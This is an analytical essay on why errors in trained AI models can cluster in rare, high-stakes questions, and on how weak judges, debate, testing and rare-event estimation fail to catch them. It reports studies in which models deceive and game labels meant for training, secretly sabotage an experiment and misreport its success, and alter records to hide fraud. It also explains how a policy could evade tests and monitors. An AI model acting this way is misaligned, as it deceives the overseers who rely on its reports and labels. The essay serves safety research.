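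In this first experiment, every user's ratings rewarded bad behaviour. That assumption is reasonable for the booking environment, where no user can see the error, but not for therapy, where many people would value an unwelcome truth. So the researchers divided the therapy users into two groups. Users whose backgrounds implied they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot rewarded encouragement, while those who came across as independent rewarded good advice. Even when only 2% of users were in the vulnerable group, the chatbot learned to recognise them from these cues and encouraged their harmful plans, but treated everyone else appropriately.

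A large honest majority doesn't prevent this. Suppose 98% of users prefer good advice and 2% prefer encouragement to do harm, and each gives a reward of 1 for the kind of answer they prefer and 0 for the other kind. A chatbot that always gives good advice earns 0.98 on average, and one that always encourages harm earns 0.02. A chatbot that adapts to the user earns 1, which a developer watching the average reward would see as a slight improvement. The majority's ratings rule out harming everyone, but they don't affect how the chatbot treats the other 2%, as long as it can tell the groups apart.

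The manipulative chatbots also often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Mixing safety examples into the training improved scores on safety tests but hardly reduced the harmful behaviour. Using another language model to remove problematic conversations from the training data worked somewhat better, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The selection argument predicts this, because a second judge removes the errors it detects and leaves those that both judges miss.

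Williams and colleagues also let the trained chatbots write out their reasoning in private. Some of it was consistent with deliberate manipulation, but mostly the chatbots found justifications for whatever training had rewarded. The experiment therefore supports the claim that errors can concentrate in poorly judged cases without much planning. It is weaker evidence of how often this happens in practice, because the users were simulated and the researchers gave them backgrounds containing the cues that distinguished the two groups.

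A later experiment found that the damage can also spread. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, simulated conversations between an assistant and a mix of benign and biased users, then trained the assistant on the resulting 20,000 exchanges. When only 10% of the users were biased, the assistant became less honest on general tests. These tests use a neutral question to establish what a model believes, then check whether it contradicts that belief under pressure, such as when it has to sell a product it knows to be harmful.

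In a related experiment, Hu and colleagues added a small share of bad medical advice to ordinary training data. With 1% bad data, the honesty scores of two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, fell by 25% and 8% respectively. But on a second test, the Llama model trained with 5% bad data was deceptive less often than the one trained with none, 21% of the time against 26%.

Bad feedback from a minority can produce errors confined to that minority, as in the therapy environment, or a general decline in honesty. A general decline affects more people, but a developer is more likely to notice it because any reasonable sample of questions will include some errors.

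The judges in these experiments were simulated users, but paid human evaluators are also vulnerable. Wen and colleagues (2024), as summarised by Williams and colleagues, found that training on human feedback can lead models to mislead evaluators into giving incorrect feedback on factual and coding questions. More recently, another model's write-up also misled the AI reviewers in the Redwood Research post.

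### Flaws that neither the judge nor the critic can find

Debate is supposed to raise c(x) where the judge is weak by having a critic point out the flaw. The penalty then depends roughly on the chance that the critic finds the flaw times the chance that the judge accepts the criticism.

An *obfuscated argument* brings the first of these chances close to zero. It contains a flaw that neither debater can find with any feasible amount of computation, though both may know it is there. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, one of which is wrong, and the critic has time to check 20. Even a critic who is certain that the conclusion is false has only a 2% chance of finding the bad step. In earlier forms of debate, a debater who could not identify the flaw lost. Buhl and colleagues explain that a dishonest debater could therefore use such an argument to force a draw. The judge can't solve this by distrusting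 every argument that is too long to check, because many honest arguments are just as long.

Prover-estimator debate removes this advantage only for stable arguments. Buhl and colleagues say the protocol returns no answer for other arguments. Returning no answer is safe but of little use to someone who needs one.

Buhl and colleagues identify other problems that a better critic would not necessarily fix. A debater might use the same term in different senses in different parts of an argument, and a judge who sees only the final subclaim would not notice. Debate with cross-examination can expose the inconsistency, but prover-estimator debate cannot. Another problem is that an honest answer may rest on knowledge that is hard to put into an argument. An experienced researcher may know that a plan will fail, having seen many similar plans fail, but be unable to show why step by step. An honest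 answer based on such knowledge can lose to a worse answer with a tidier argument.

Bowkis and colleagues add a case in which every part of the argument is sound. Suppose ten papers each provide evidence that halves the odds that a new model is scheming. If the papers are independent, together they reduce the odds about a thousandfold. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how models work, and the theory is wrong, they may provide no evidence at all. A judge could examine any of the papers, correctly find no mistake in it, and still accept a conclusion that is far too confident. According to Bowkis and colleagues, existing oversight protocols have no satisfactory way to handle such shared uncertainty.

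### Are grave errors easier to notice?

This would matter much less if the errors that judges miss were mostly trivial. Buhl and colleagues think that plausible, but they do not rely on it in their safety case. They have no good way to tell where the judge fails or what the resulting errors would do, so they assume that every remaining error has the worst possible outcome.

The policy that started with 10% wrong answers shows how much the suggestion could help. Suppose half of the errors are grave, and grave errors do 1,000 times as much harm as minor ones. Training removes 99% of the harm if the grave errors are the conspicuous ones, but only 40% if they are the subtle ones. The judge notices as many errors in one case as in the other, both before and after training, so the developer can't tell from the judge's verdicts which case applies.

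We have good reasons to expect the favourable case for many questions. If a change to a payment system charges every customer twice, a single test transaction will reveal it. A pharmacist is more likely to query a tenfold overdose than a dose that is 5% too high. People also tend to check more carefully when they know the stakes are high. In both examples, the judge can see the damage, or a clear sign of it, before giving a verdict, and knows what to look for.

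When the consequences come after the rating, their severity does not help the judge. In Williams and colleagues' advice environment, the users who enjoyed their first cigarette gave good ratings long before any illness could develop. The customer with the imaginary flight booking may not find out until they reach the airport. A payment system with a security gap can process every test transaction correctly before a thief finds the gap, and the size of the eventual loss does not affect how the code looks to a reviewer.

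Sometimes nobody can safely observe the consequences of an error, such as a mistaken assessment of a dangerous model. Buhl and colleagues also consider sabotage in which an agent's papers are subtly misleading over a long period but never technically false, so a judge would not see a grave error in any single statement.

Severity can even make errors harder to notice. In the therapy environment, some users rewarded bad advice because they depended on the chatbot. The same dependence would make a real person more likely to follow that advice.

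It is also not enough for grave errors to be easier to notice on average. Suppose that 95% of grave errors are conspicuous and 5% are subtle. The training described above removes 96% of the harm from grave errors, but three quarters of the remaining harm comes from the subtle ones. The amount of harm left therefore depends mainly on the subtle errors, and a developer would have to look for those specifically.

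A policy that deliberately concentrates its errors is even harder to contain this way. In the three-class example, high-stakes questions had an expected penalty of 0.5. Suppose the judge instead noticed every lie on them, raising the penalty to 1. Lying on the whole class would then use 0.001 of loss, exactly the budget, and the harm would fall from 1.008 to 1.000 per question. The penalty cannot rise further unless the developer punishes grave errors more heavily. Better detection does increase the training pressure against these lies, so the hope of Buhl and colleagues is a reasonable basis for predicting which accidental errors will survive. But better detection does little to lower the worst case under a fixed loss budget.

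### Carrying good behaviour over to poorly judged questions

If the judge can't be improved enough, a developer might train the model on tasks the judge can evaluate well and hope that the good behaviour carries over to harder ones. Bowkis and colleagues treat this as the main alternative to better oversight. They point out that a developer who can't evaluate the model on the difficult task also can't measure whether the good behaviour has carried over.

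The hope has some basis, because a model may find it simpler to learn "give the right answer" than to learn all the ways in which a judge goes wrong. In earlier experiments, a strong model trained on a weaker model's answers avoided some of the weaker model's mistakes but copied others. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) argues that some judging errors, such as "agree with the user", are also simple and therefore easy to learn.

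One method labels each training example with a description of the judge, including the judge's faults. If some judges like agreement, the model can then learn to agree with judges described that way, instead of learning to agree in general. When people use the model, the label describes a judge without that fault, and the model should answer as it would for such a judge.

One of Harris and colleagues' two experiments used one-digit addition. A user proposes an answer, and the model, Qwen2.5-7B, agrees or disagrees. When the user is wrong, the model receives a reward of 1 for disagreeing and s for agreeing, where s measures how much the judge favours agreement. The expected penalty for wrongly agreeing is therefore 1 − s. During training, s ranged from 0.5 to 1.5. If these values are equally likely, the penalty averages zero, so a model without labels for s gains nothing on average by correcting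 the user. With labels, the model can learn that correcting the user earns more reward when s is low. Harris and colleagues then tested it with a label for s = 0, outside the training range.

| | Rate of wrongful agreement | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| Trained without labels | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Trained with shuffled labels | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Trained with correct labels | 21.6% | 73.8% |

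The averages for correct labels combine two different outcomes. Harris and colleagues ran the training nine times with different random starting points. Six runs learned to follow the labels well, and the other three never stopped agreeing with the user.

In the other experiment, the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on political articles with a progressive or conservative slant, each labelled with its slant, and then asked it for unbiased writing. Its responses were even-handed 64.8% of the time, compared with 49.8% after training without labels. The original model scored 82.0% before any of this training, so the labels prevented only part of the decline. The grader was an AI model closely related to the one that wrote the training articles, and Harris and colleagues treat the result as only indicative.

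Both experiments are small, and in both the researchers created the judge's fault and could describe it exactly. A developer with a real judge would first have to find out where it goes wrong, and the errors that remain after training are disproportionately those that nobody has noticed. The addition experiment suggests that descriptions that don't match the judge don't help. When the labels were shuffled, the model agreed with wrong answers as often as it did with no labels.

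## What happens when training questions are mostly easy or common

A judge who would catch a wrong answer has no effect on training if the question never comes up. Developers have good reasons to train on questions that are easy to collect and grade, and mistakes on these questions seldom do serious harm. They have millions of past coding exercises to draw on, but hardly any past decisions about whether to release a dangerous model. The training distribution μ therefore usually differs from the deployment distribution ν, and high-stakes questions are likely to be rarer in training than in deployment.

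In the threshold rule, the factor ν(x)/μ(x) makes lies more attractive on questions that are more common in use than in training. This mismatch also weakens any guarantee about average error. The 5ε bound of Brown-Cohen and colleagues holds only when questions come up with the frequencies in the training distribution μ. If some questions are ten times as common in use as in training, the error rate in use can reach 50ε, which is half of all answers when ε = 0.01.

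### When a policy can afford a whole class

Let C be a class of questions, μ(C) its share of the training questions and c(C) the average penalty for a lie in that class. Lying on every question in C adds μ(C)c(C) to the average loss, so the policy can afford the whole class whenever

μ(C) ≤ ε / c(C).

This condition does not depend on the stakes or on the class's share of questions in deployment. In the three-class example, ε is 0.001 and the penalty on high-stakes questions is 0.5, so the limit on their training share is 0.2%. Above that limit, the policy can lie on at most a fraction ε/(μ(C)c(C)) of the class.

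In the next table, the high-stakes class stays at 0.1% of questions in use, while its share of training questions varies. The other two classes make up the rest of the training questions in their usual proportions.

| Training share of the high-stakes class | Loss from lying on the whole class | As a share of the budget | Fraction of the class the policy can lie on | Worst harm per question in use |
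|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | All | 1.017 |
| 0.01% | 0.00005 | 5% | All | 1.016 |
| 0.1% | 0.0005 | 50% | All | 1.008 |
| 10% | 0.05 | 5,000% | 2% | 0.020 |

The first three rows hardly differ in harm, because the policy's budget already covers every high-stakes lie at a share of 0.1%. Making high-stakes questions rarer only frees some budget for lies on hard-to-judge questions, which do little damage. But further training helps less when high-stakes questions are rarer. The budget at which the policy has to start giving up high-stakes lies drops from 0.0005 at a share of 0.1% to 0.00005 at 0.01%, and at a share of zero, no value of ε is small enough. A share of 10% cuts the worst harm by a factor of about 50, which is why adding such questions on purpose is attractive.

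Even if a topic is common in training, its dangerous questions may be rare. Suppose that 10% of training questions are about payment systems, but only one in a hundred of those involves a change that could lose customers' money. These make up 0.1% of all training questions, so the policy can lie on every one of them and still be nearly optimal. The condition applies to any set of questions that the policy can tell apart from the rest, however the developer has sorted them.

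Some questions cannot occur in training at all. In *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Every training question comes from an earlier year, so the misbehaviour adds nothing to the training loss. A model would not necessarily lie on questions like these, though. Training does not push its answers to them in either direction, so they depend on what the model carries over from other questions.

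### How rare questions get wrong answers by accident

Training can produce the same pattern in a model that has no hidden goal. Suppose each step of gradient descent uses 1,000 questions. A class that makes up 0.01% of the training questions appears in about one step in ten, usually as a single question with a thousandth of the total influence on the update. Between those appearances, the other questions keep changing the same parameters. In reinforcement learning, the model also has to happen to try a better answer before it can learn it, and it gets few tries on a rare class. Unless what the model learns from common questions carries over to the rare class, it learns that class late and badly.

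In the crude model of training described earlier, high-stakes questions made up 0.1% of the training questions, and the policy still got 92% of them wrong when the average loss had fallen to 0.001. If they make up 0.01% instead, the policy gets 99% of them wrong at the same loss. If they make up 10%, it gets none of them wrong, and all the remaining errors are on hard-to-judge questions.

Real models have trouble with rare material too. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes a steep power law in web text, where most pieces of knowledge appear infrequently and make up what researchers call the long tail. *LongTail-Swap* (2025) tests how well language models handle the rare words in their own training text, and describes such words as a known problem for models of all sizes. Performance on them improved when the training text grew from 10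 million to 100 million words and the model stayed the same size. That fits the idea that the number of examples matters, since a rare word's share of the text need not change when the text grows. But this evidence is about vocabulary, so it doesn't establish that models are less honest or less careful on rare questions.

Accidental errors can also cluster for reasons with no obvious connection to rarity. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) varied the names and numbers in school mathematics problems to make about 100,000 versions of each. Three small models answered nearly all of them correctly. To filter out random slips, the researchers had each model answer many times and counted only the majority answer. For three combinations of model and problem, 81% to 86% of the failures shared a single value of one variable. One model, given the ratio of sugar to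 water in a drink, kept converting cups into teaspoons whenever the ratio had exactly one cup of water. Another repeatedly got the wrong result when the problem's fraction was 2/7.

Nobody would suspect these models of choosing 2/7 for its consequences. A cluster of errors in a rare, high-stakes class is therefore weak evidence of strategy. A better test would compare questions that are equally rare and equally hard but differ in stakes. Accidental errors should be about as common in both groups, while a strategic policy would make more errors on the high-stakes questions.

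### What an ordinary test can rule out

If a class of questions makes up 0.1% of all questions, a developer who tests a model on 10,000 random questions will include about 10 from that class. A model with a true failure rate of p in that class will get all 10 right with probability (1 − p)¹⁰, which is 5% when p is about 0.26. A perfect score on those 10 questions therefore rules out only failure rates above about 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

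If the policy lied on every high-stakes question, all 10 answers would be wrong, and a developer who examined that class separately would notice. A policy that lies on a fifth of them has an 11% chance of answering all 10 correctly and passing the test, and its lies do 0.2 harm per question, nearly 90 times as much as random lying. Ruling out a failure rate above 1% takes 299 high-stakes questions without a failure, which means drawing about 300,000 questions at random. Getting the harm from this class below the random liar's 0.0023 means ruling out failure rates above 0.23%, which takes about 1,300 high-stakes questions, or 1.3 million random ones.

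A developer who knows which questions are high-stakes can avoid most of this sampling by collecting 1,300 of them directly, provided that someone can mark the answers. A developer who doesn't know the dangerous class needs a much larger random sample, and one who looks only at overall accuracy may not notice the class at all, because ten wrong answers in 10,000 lower the score by a tenth of a percentage point. Standard benchmarks can make such errors even harder to see. *LongTail-Swap* found that three widely used language tests avoid most rare words, and Badhe and colleagues argue more broadly that current evaluation practices obscure what happens in the tail.

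### Searching for the rare question

The 26% limit holds wherever the policy's errors occur, as long as the tester can recognise them and the policy does not behave differently in tests. Methods that need fewer samples must assume something about where or how failures occur. Most use *importance sampling*, which draws samples from a distribution where failures are more common and then corrects for the change. If a tester makes a class 100 times more common, each failure in that class counts as a hundredth of a failure. The correction is exact, but the reduction in samples depends on how well the tester can predict where failures occur.

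Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, began the recent work on this problem. They fed small models with one to four layers random text from a precisely specified distribution, and estimated how often a particular token (a word or part of one) would be the model's top choice. The true probabilities lay between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Importance sampling, which searches for inputs that produce the token, gave better estimates than methods that extrapolate from the model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. But nobody had trained these models to hide a behaviour. Wu and Hilton also discuss deceptive models whose misbehaviour has a trigger that no search could find.

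Search can fail even without a hidden trigger. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, used the same benchmark, where the true probabilities come from running each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs. For the rarest tokens, the search methods often found no input that worked and estimated the probability as zero, which in a safety test would look like perfect behaviour. The older activation method avoided zeros but overestimated the probabilities.

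Parulekar and Liu's alternative also works on activations but breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. A one-in-a-million event, for example, might become six steps that each succeed one time in ten. Each step keeps the activations that bring the target token closest to being the top choice, then varies them to start the next step. The estimates were less biased than the older method's but varied more. The method also assumes that the activations behind a failure follow a distribution fitted to ordinary ones, and when the fit was poor in the tail, the estimates were sometimes far too low. A policy with a hidden trigger could produce activations unlike any in the ordinary sample.

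Kim and colleagues used the clusters they had found to make sampling more efficient. Their method samples some versions of a problem, identifies which values are over-represented among the failures, and samples those values more often in the next round. In the best case it needed 156 times fewer model runs than uniform sampling for the same precision. But the method needs some failures to start from. The researchers left out combinations of model and problem where failures were too rare to measure reliably, and a carefully hidden failure would be similarly rare.

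*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only a model's replies, so it works on commercial systems. The researchers tested ten open models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and estimated the probability of extremely long replies with as few as 200 queries. The search moves from long replies to longer ones, so it needs failures that come in degrees. A model that answers honestly right up to the trigger gives the search no partial failures to follow. The prompts also come from an artificial distribution, and the researchers warn against reading the results as rates in real use.

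### Forecasting from ordinary questions

A developer could instead test a modest number of questions and extrapolate to the number expected in use. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) do this using each question's *elicitation probability* p, the chance that the model responds to it with the behaviour of interest. Even a question that the model nearly always handles well may have a p slightly above zero. They convert each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and take the ten highest scores in the test. For many kinds of distribution, the highest scores rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of questions, so a line fitted to these ten predicts the score of the worst question in a much larger set.

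In one experiment, Jones and colleagues used 900 attempts to obtain dangerous chemical or biological information to forecast the highest probability of success among 90,000 such attempts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. In another experiment, they varied the standing instructions given to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and measured how often it chose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. Their forecast of the probability of such answers under the worst instructions was off by 0.05 on average.

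The method assumes that test questions and real questions come from the same distribution, that attackers do not adapt to the model, and that the worst cases continue a trend already visible in milder ones. A model that concentrates its lies on high-stakes questions breaks that trend, because its probability of lying jumps from near 0 to 1 on those questions. If they make up 0.1% of all questions, a sample of 900 has a 41% chance of containing none. In that case, the ten highest scores would all come from other questions, while 90,000 questions in use would include about 90 high-stakes ones.

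OpenAI's approach is closer to plain sampling. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took users' conversations with an earlier model and had a new model write the next reply. Another model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations across four releases. Among disallowed-content categories whose rate changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of deliberately difficult prompts.

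The predicted rates were less dependable. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate in only 11 of the 20 categories than assuming that nothing would change. The largest error was for a form of reward hacking that the researchers call calculator hacking. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the actual rate was 35.2. The researchers attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated tools and the real ones.

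Because the questions come from real use, this method largely removes the mismatch between μ and ν from the test, though not from training. It also makes no assumption about which questions the policy lies on. The models showed signs of suspecting a test about as rarely as they did in real traffic, so they had less opportunity to behave well only during evaluation.

Detection still depends on the grader recognising the lie and on such lies being common enough. The researchers set their threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour at about 0.003% of replies. Lying on every high-stakes question in the worked example would produce about 33 times that rate. But lies on a class that made up only 0.002% of questions would fall below the threshold, even if each did enough damage to make the total harm just as large. OpenAI points out that simulating more traffic improves coverage but takes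 more computing power.

### Rare answers to a known question

A failure can also be rare because the model seldom produces it when asked the same question repeatedly. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small models. When they took only the most likely reply to each request, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of them. When they sampled 10,000 replies to each, it complied at least once with 74% of the requests.

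One study estimated the chance of rare harmful replies by altering the model's activations to make them more common, then using importance sampling to correct for the change. Its estimates matched those from direct sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies. Harmless-looking changes in wording made a large difference. Rephrasing one request raised Llama's estimated chance of a harmful reply from about one in eight million to 28%, so a low estimate for one question is little evidence about similarly worded questions.

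Other methods can estimate the probability of rarer replies. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) adjusted the model's weights to make the failure more likely, and tested this method on more than 300 events with probabilities as low as one in a billion. In the setting that was easiest to verify, it was over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling for events rarer than one in ten million. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) left the model unchanged and devoted more of the sampling to partial replies that seemed likely to end in failure.

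*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) estimates failure rates by comparing a model before and after safety training and exaggerating the difference in reverse until failures become common. It then extrapolates back to the model the developer wants to release. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rates found by direct counting. The method works only if safety training affected the failure in question, and exaggeration can bring out the wrong failures. On one programming task, the exaggerated version produced none of the faulty programs that the released model wrote. Importance sampling then estimated the failure rate at about a seventy-fifth of its true value, while extrapolation overestimated it by only 31%.

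These methods would help with a policy that lies at random on a question the tester already has. They help little against the concentrated liar, which lies every time it gets a high-stakes question, because a single reply exposes it once the tester has such a question and can judge the answer. All four methods also need an automatic way to recognise a failure. Angell and colleagues concede that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could produce harmful replies that their judge fails to detect.

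### Estimating without finding an example

If no search will find the trigger, the remaining option is to estimate the probability of misbehaviour from the model's internal workings, without producing an instance of it. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* sets out this aim. The main danger it describes is a deceptive model, because developers usually reduce rare failures by finding inputs that cause them and training on those, which doesn't fix failures on inputs they can't find. Hilton likewise considers methods that examine a model's internals more promising than methods that use only its replies. A tester in 2026 can write "the year is 2032" in a prompt, but a model that checks for more convincing evidence of the date might not react, even though the mechanism that checks the date would still be somewhere in its weights.

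Research on such methods is at an early stage. Parulekar and Liu describe a 2026 technique that needs no samples, but it applies to networks with random, untrained weights. Their tests and those of Wu and Hilton used trained language models with at most four layers and estimated the probability of a single token. A misleading review of a payment system would be many paragraphs long, and a developer would first need to define formally what makes it misleading.

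## Whether present models treat high-stakes questions differently

The worst case in the worked example needs a policy that picks out high-stakes questions and lies on them. A model has to meet four requirements to do this on purpose:

- It recognises which questions are high-stakes.
- It has an aim that a wrong answer would serve.
- It holds that aim across contexts, not just in a few unusual situations.
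- It is selective, and behaves well enough elsewhere to stay within the loss budget.

A model can do a lot of damage even if its aim is active in only one context in ten. If it lies on a tenth of the high-stakes questions and answers everything else correctly, the harm is 0.1 per question, more than 40 times the harm from random lying at ε = 0.001. The model has less room for error in choosing which questions to lie on. A policy that lies on every high-stakes question has 0.0005 of its loss budget left, enough to lie on at most one routine question in 1,764.

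### Recognising the stakes

To look for signs of recognition inside a model, researchers can use a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a property of the text from the model's activations. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B, an open model, to detect conversations that could lead to significant harm. Each probe combines the activations for all the tokens of a conversation into one score, then converts it into a probability that the conversation is high-stakes. One version averages over short runs of tokens and keeps the highest average, which suits a long conversation with a single dangerous passage.

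The probes were trained on synthetic conversations and also worked well on realistic ones. They did about as well as medium-sized language models given the same task, with a tiny fraction of the compute, because Llama already computes the activations when it answers.

So Llama's activations contain information about stakes, but that information doesn't necessarily affect its answers. A probe can also do well by detecting the topic, since conversations about medicine are more often high-stakes than conversations about films, and any competent language model represents the topic of a conversation. A policy that concentrates its lies on high-stakes questions has to make finer distinctions, such as which of two similar changes to a payment system could lose customers' money. To find out whether a model's answers depend on the stakes, researchers have to change the consequences of an answer and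 see whether the answer changes.

### An aim that a wrong answer would serve

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which the model under test acts as a judge. It reads a transcript of another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, refusing an instruction on ethical grounds, and must label whether Sonnet did what its operator asked. The 18 transcripts concern either experiments meant to distress AI models or systems for political surveillance. Sonnet refuses in all of them, so the correct label is always "non-compliant".

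The prompt includes a sentence on how the developer will use the judge's label. In the standard version, the developer trains future models not to behave like the transcripts labelled "non-compliant", so the correct label would discourage refusals like Sonnet's. In the reversed version, the developer trains them not to behave like the transcripts labelled "compliant". Another version omits the sentence.

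Claude Mythos Preview chose the wrong label in 85.6% of 90 calls with the standard sentence, 27.8% with no sentence and 16.7% with the reversed one. Without the sentence, wrong labels usually came from reading the question loosely, for example by treating a model that refuses a harmful order as complying with a higher rule. About a third of its errors with the standard sentence might therefore have happened anyway, and the stated consequence accounts for the rest. Claude Opus 4.8's error rate fell further, from 74.4% with the standard sentence to 3.3% with the reversed one. The other three Claude models were wrong in 62% to 83% of standard calls. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 were wrong in 1% to 14%.

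In some of their written reasoning, the Claude models acknowledged that Sonnet had refused, then chose the wrong label to stop future models from learning to obey such orders. Many people would sympathise with that aim, but a developer who trained on these labels would get false ones in exactly the cases that would change a future model's values.

The rates are not typical of judging in general, because Lynch and colleagues deliberately chose refusals that Claude models tend to regard as morally important. They did not look equally hard for subjects that might provoke other developers' models. The 90 calls also cover only 18 transcripts. The firmest result is the change within each model, because the transcript and the correct label stay the same while the consequence varies.

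The evidence on more dangerous aims, such as seeking power, comes mainly from developers. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April for Mythos Preview, describes checking training tasks for rewards that would encourage a model to acquire resources or influence beyond the task. No task scored highly, and monitoring during training found no sign of unexpected coherent goals. However, Anthropic concedes that such checks are less likely to catch bad behaviour that a model picks up before this stage of training, or that emerges by accident from harmless-looking data.

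### Holding the aim across contexts

Lynch and colleagues also tested models as agents in simulated workplaces. They ran each model 20 times per scenario and used GPT-5.5 to classify what happened. In one scenario, the agent works at an AI company on an experiment that would remove a model's ability to report on its own states. The agent has already objected and lost the argument. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid the interference in 11. In one of these runs, it reported that the experiment had succeeded and admitted the interference only when the project lead asked direct questions.

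In another scenario, a founder who is closing a company asks the agent for help with the paperwork. The records show a $35,000 payment to the founder's personal account, and the founder wants to hide the payment. The researchers counted how often each model altered records in a way that could hide evidence of fraud.

The next table compares the eight models with published rates in both scenarios and in the labelling experiment.

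| Model | Secretly sabotaged the experiment | Openly interfered with the experiment | Altered records to hide fraud | Chose the wrong label (standard version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 40% | 30% | 1.1% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 5% | 50% | 85% | 14.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0% | 40% | 100% | 12.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 35% | 65% | 11.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 65% | 40% | 62.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 10% | 15% | 83.3% |
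| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 25% | 5% | 74.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 55% | 0% | 82.2% |

The sabotage scenario and many of the labelling transcripts concern the treatment of AI models. A Claude model with a stable aim of protecting other models by any means should have acted secretly on that aim in both. The Claude models usually chose false labels, but in the sabotage scenario they often interfered openly and never secretly. Gemini 3.1 Pro did the reverse.

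The fraud scenario mostly tests whether a model obeys a dishonest user, so a model could have a high rate there without having a goal of its own. GPT-5.5 altered the records for the founder in some runs, but in another it leaked the facts to a lawyer and warned the investors. These actions look more like reactions to particular situations than like one goal pursued in all of them.

The table can't rule out a consistent aim. A model that committed no sabotage in twenty runs could still have a true sabotage rate of up to about 16%. The researchers were also searching for failures and refined their scenarios against only a few of the models, so a low rate may mean they didn't find a situation in which that model would commit sabotage.

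### Behaving well elsewhere

The same experiments give some evidence about selectivity. When Lynch and colleagues varied the labelling task by spelling out that an ethical refusal still counts as non-compliant, Mythos Preview's wrong labels fell from 85.6% to 6.7%. But it gave the right label only about 18% of the time. In the remaining calls it gave no valid label, mostly because it openly refused to choose.

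In another variation, the researchers kept the looser definition but added an official option to decline. The Claude models then declined in most calls, but Sonnet 4.6 still chose the wrong label in 26.7% of calls, Opus 4.8 in 16.7% and Mythos Preview in 4.4%. Those errors are hard to explain as the result of a forced choice, and they almost disappeared when the researchers reversed the consequence.

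A policy that kept its errors hidden would avoid open refusals, which show the developer where to look. It would also avoid writing down its reasons, which the Claude models often did. In the sabotage scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro concealed its actions more often, but in 12 of 20 runs it also wrote that it might be in a test. None of these experiments measured how the same models behaved on thousands of routine tasks, so they don't establish whether any model could keep its rate of lying on such tasks below one in 1,764.

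Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) discusses selectivity as part of covert capabilities, the abilities that would let a model deliberately undermine its oversight. Anthropic considers strong covert capabilities unlikely in its current models. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the evidence is that the models are bad at reasoning without writing it down, disguising their actions and choosing when to act. Mowshowitz objects that this evidence comes from evaluations, and that a model with strong covert capabilities might recognise an evaluation and hide them. Anthropic lists as a limitation that it may have underestimated these capabilities.

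### How Anthropic assesses rare misbehaviour

The August report covers Claude Mythos 5 and a somewhat stronger model, "Model 2", which Anthropic uses only internally. Anthropic divides misalignment that it has not yet discovered into two kinds. *Pervasive* misalignment appears across a broad range of inputs, so training or testing should reveal it. *Context-dependent* misalignment appears only under conditions narrow enough for testing to miss. For each kind, the expected harm is

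chance that it exists × harm it would do × share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent.

Anthropic reaches different conclusions about the two kinds:

| | Pervasive | Context-dependent |
|---|---|---|
| Before safeguards | Very unlikely to exist in a severe form | Low expected harm, with less confidence |
| Safeguards against catastrophic harm | Somewhat likely to work | Likely to work |

A policy that lies only on high-stakes questions is a form of context-dependent misalignment. Most of Anthropic's reasons for ruling out pervasive misalignment also apply to this kind, but less strongly. Earlier models have shown no severe misalignment in ordinary use, and tests of the new ones have found none, but a behaviour with a rare trigger could have escaped notice in both use and testing. Anthropic adds that a model would have to get many steps right to cause a catastrophe, and that current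 models are not capable enough to do so.

In April, Anthropic also argued that context-dependent misalignment was not very worrying because it saw no reason to expect such behaviour to be strategic, covert or consistent across contexts. The main danger it saw was that a context which reliably triggers bad behaviour might also be a good opportunity to do damage, which it thought would be rare but possible. In strategic concentration, the opportunity is itself the trigger, so the two always coincide. Mowshowitz makes a similar objection to the August report, pointing out that the context could simply be that the model stands to gain a lot, in which case context-dependent misalignment might be no less dangerous than the pervasive kind.

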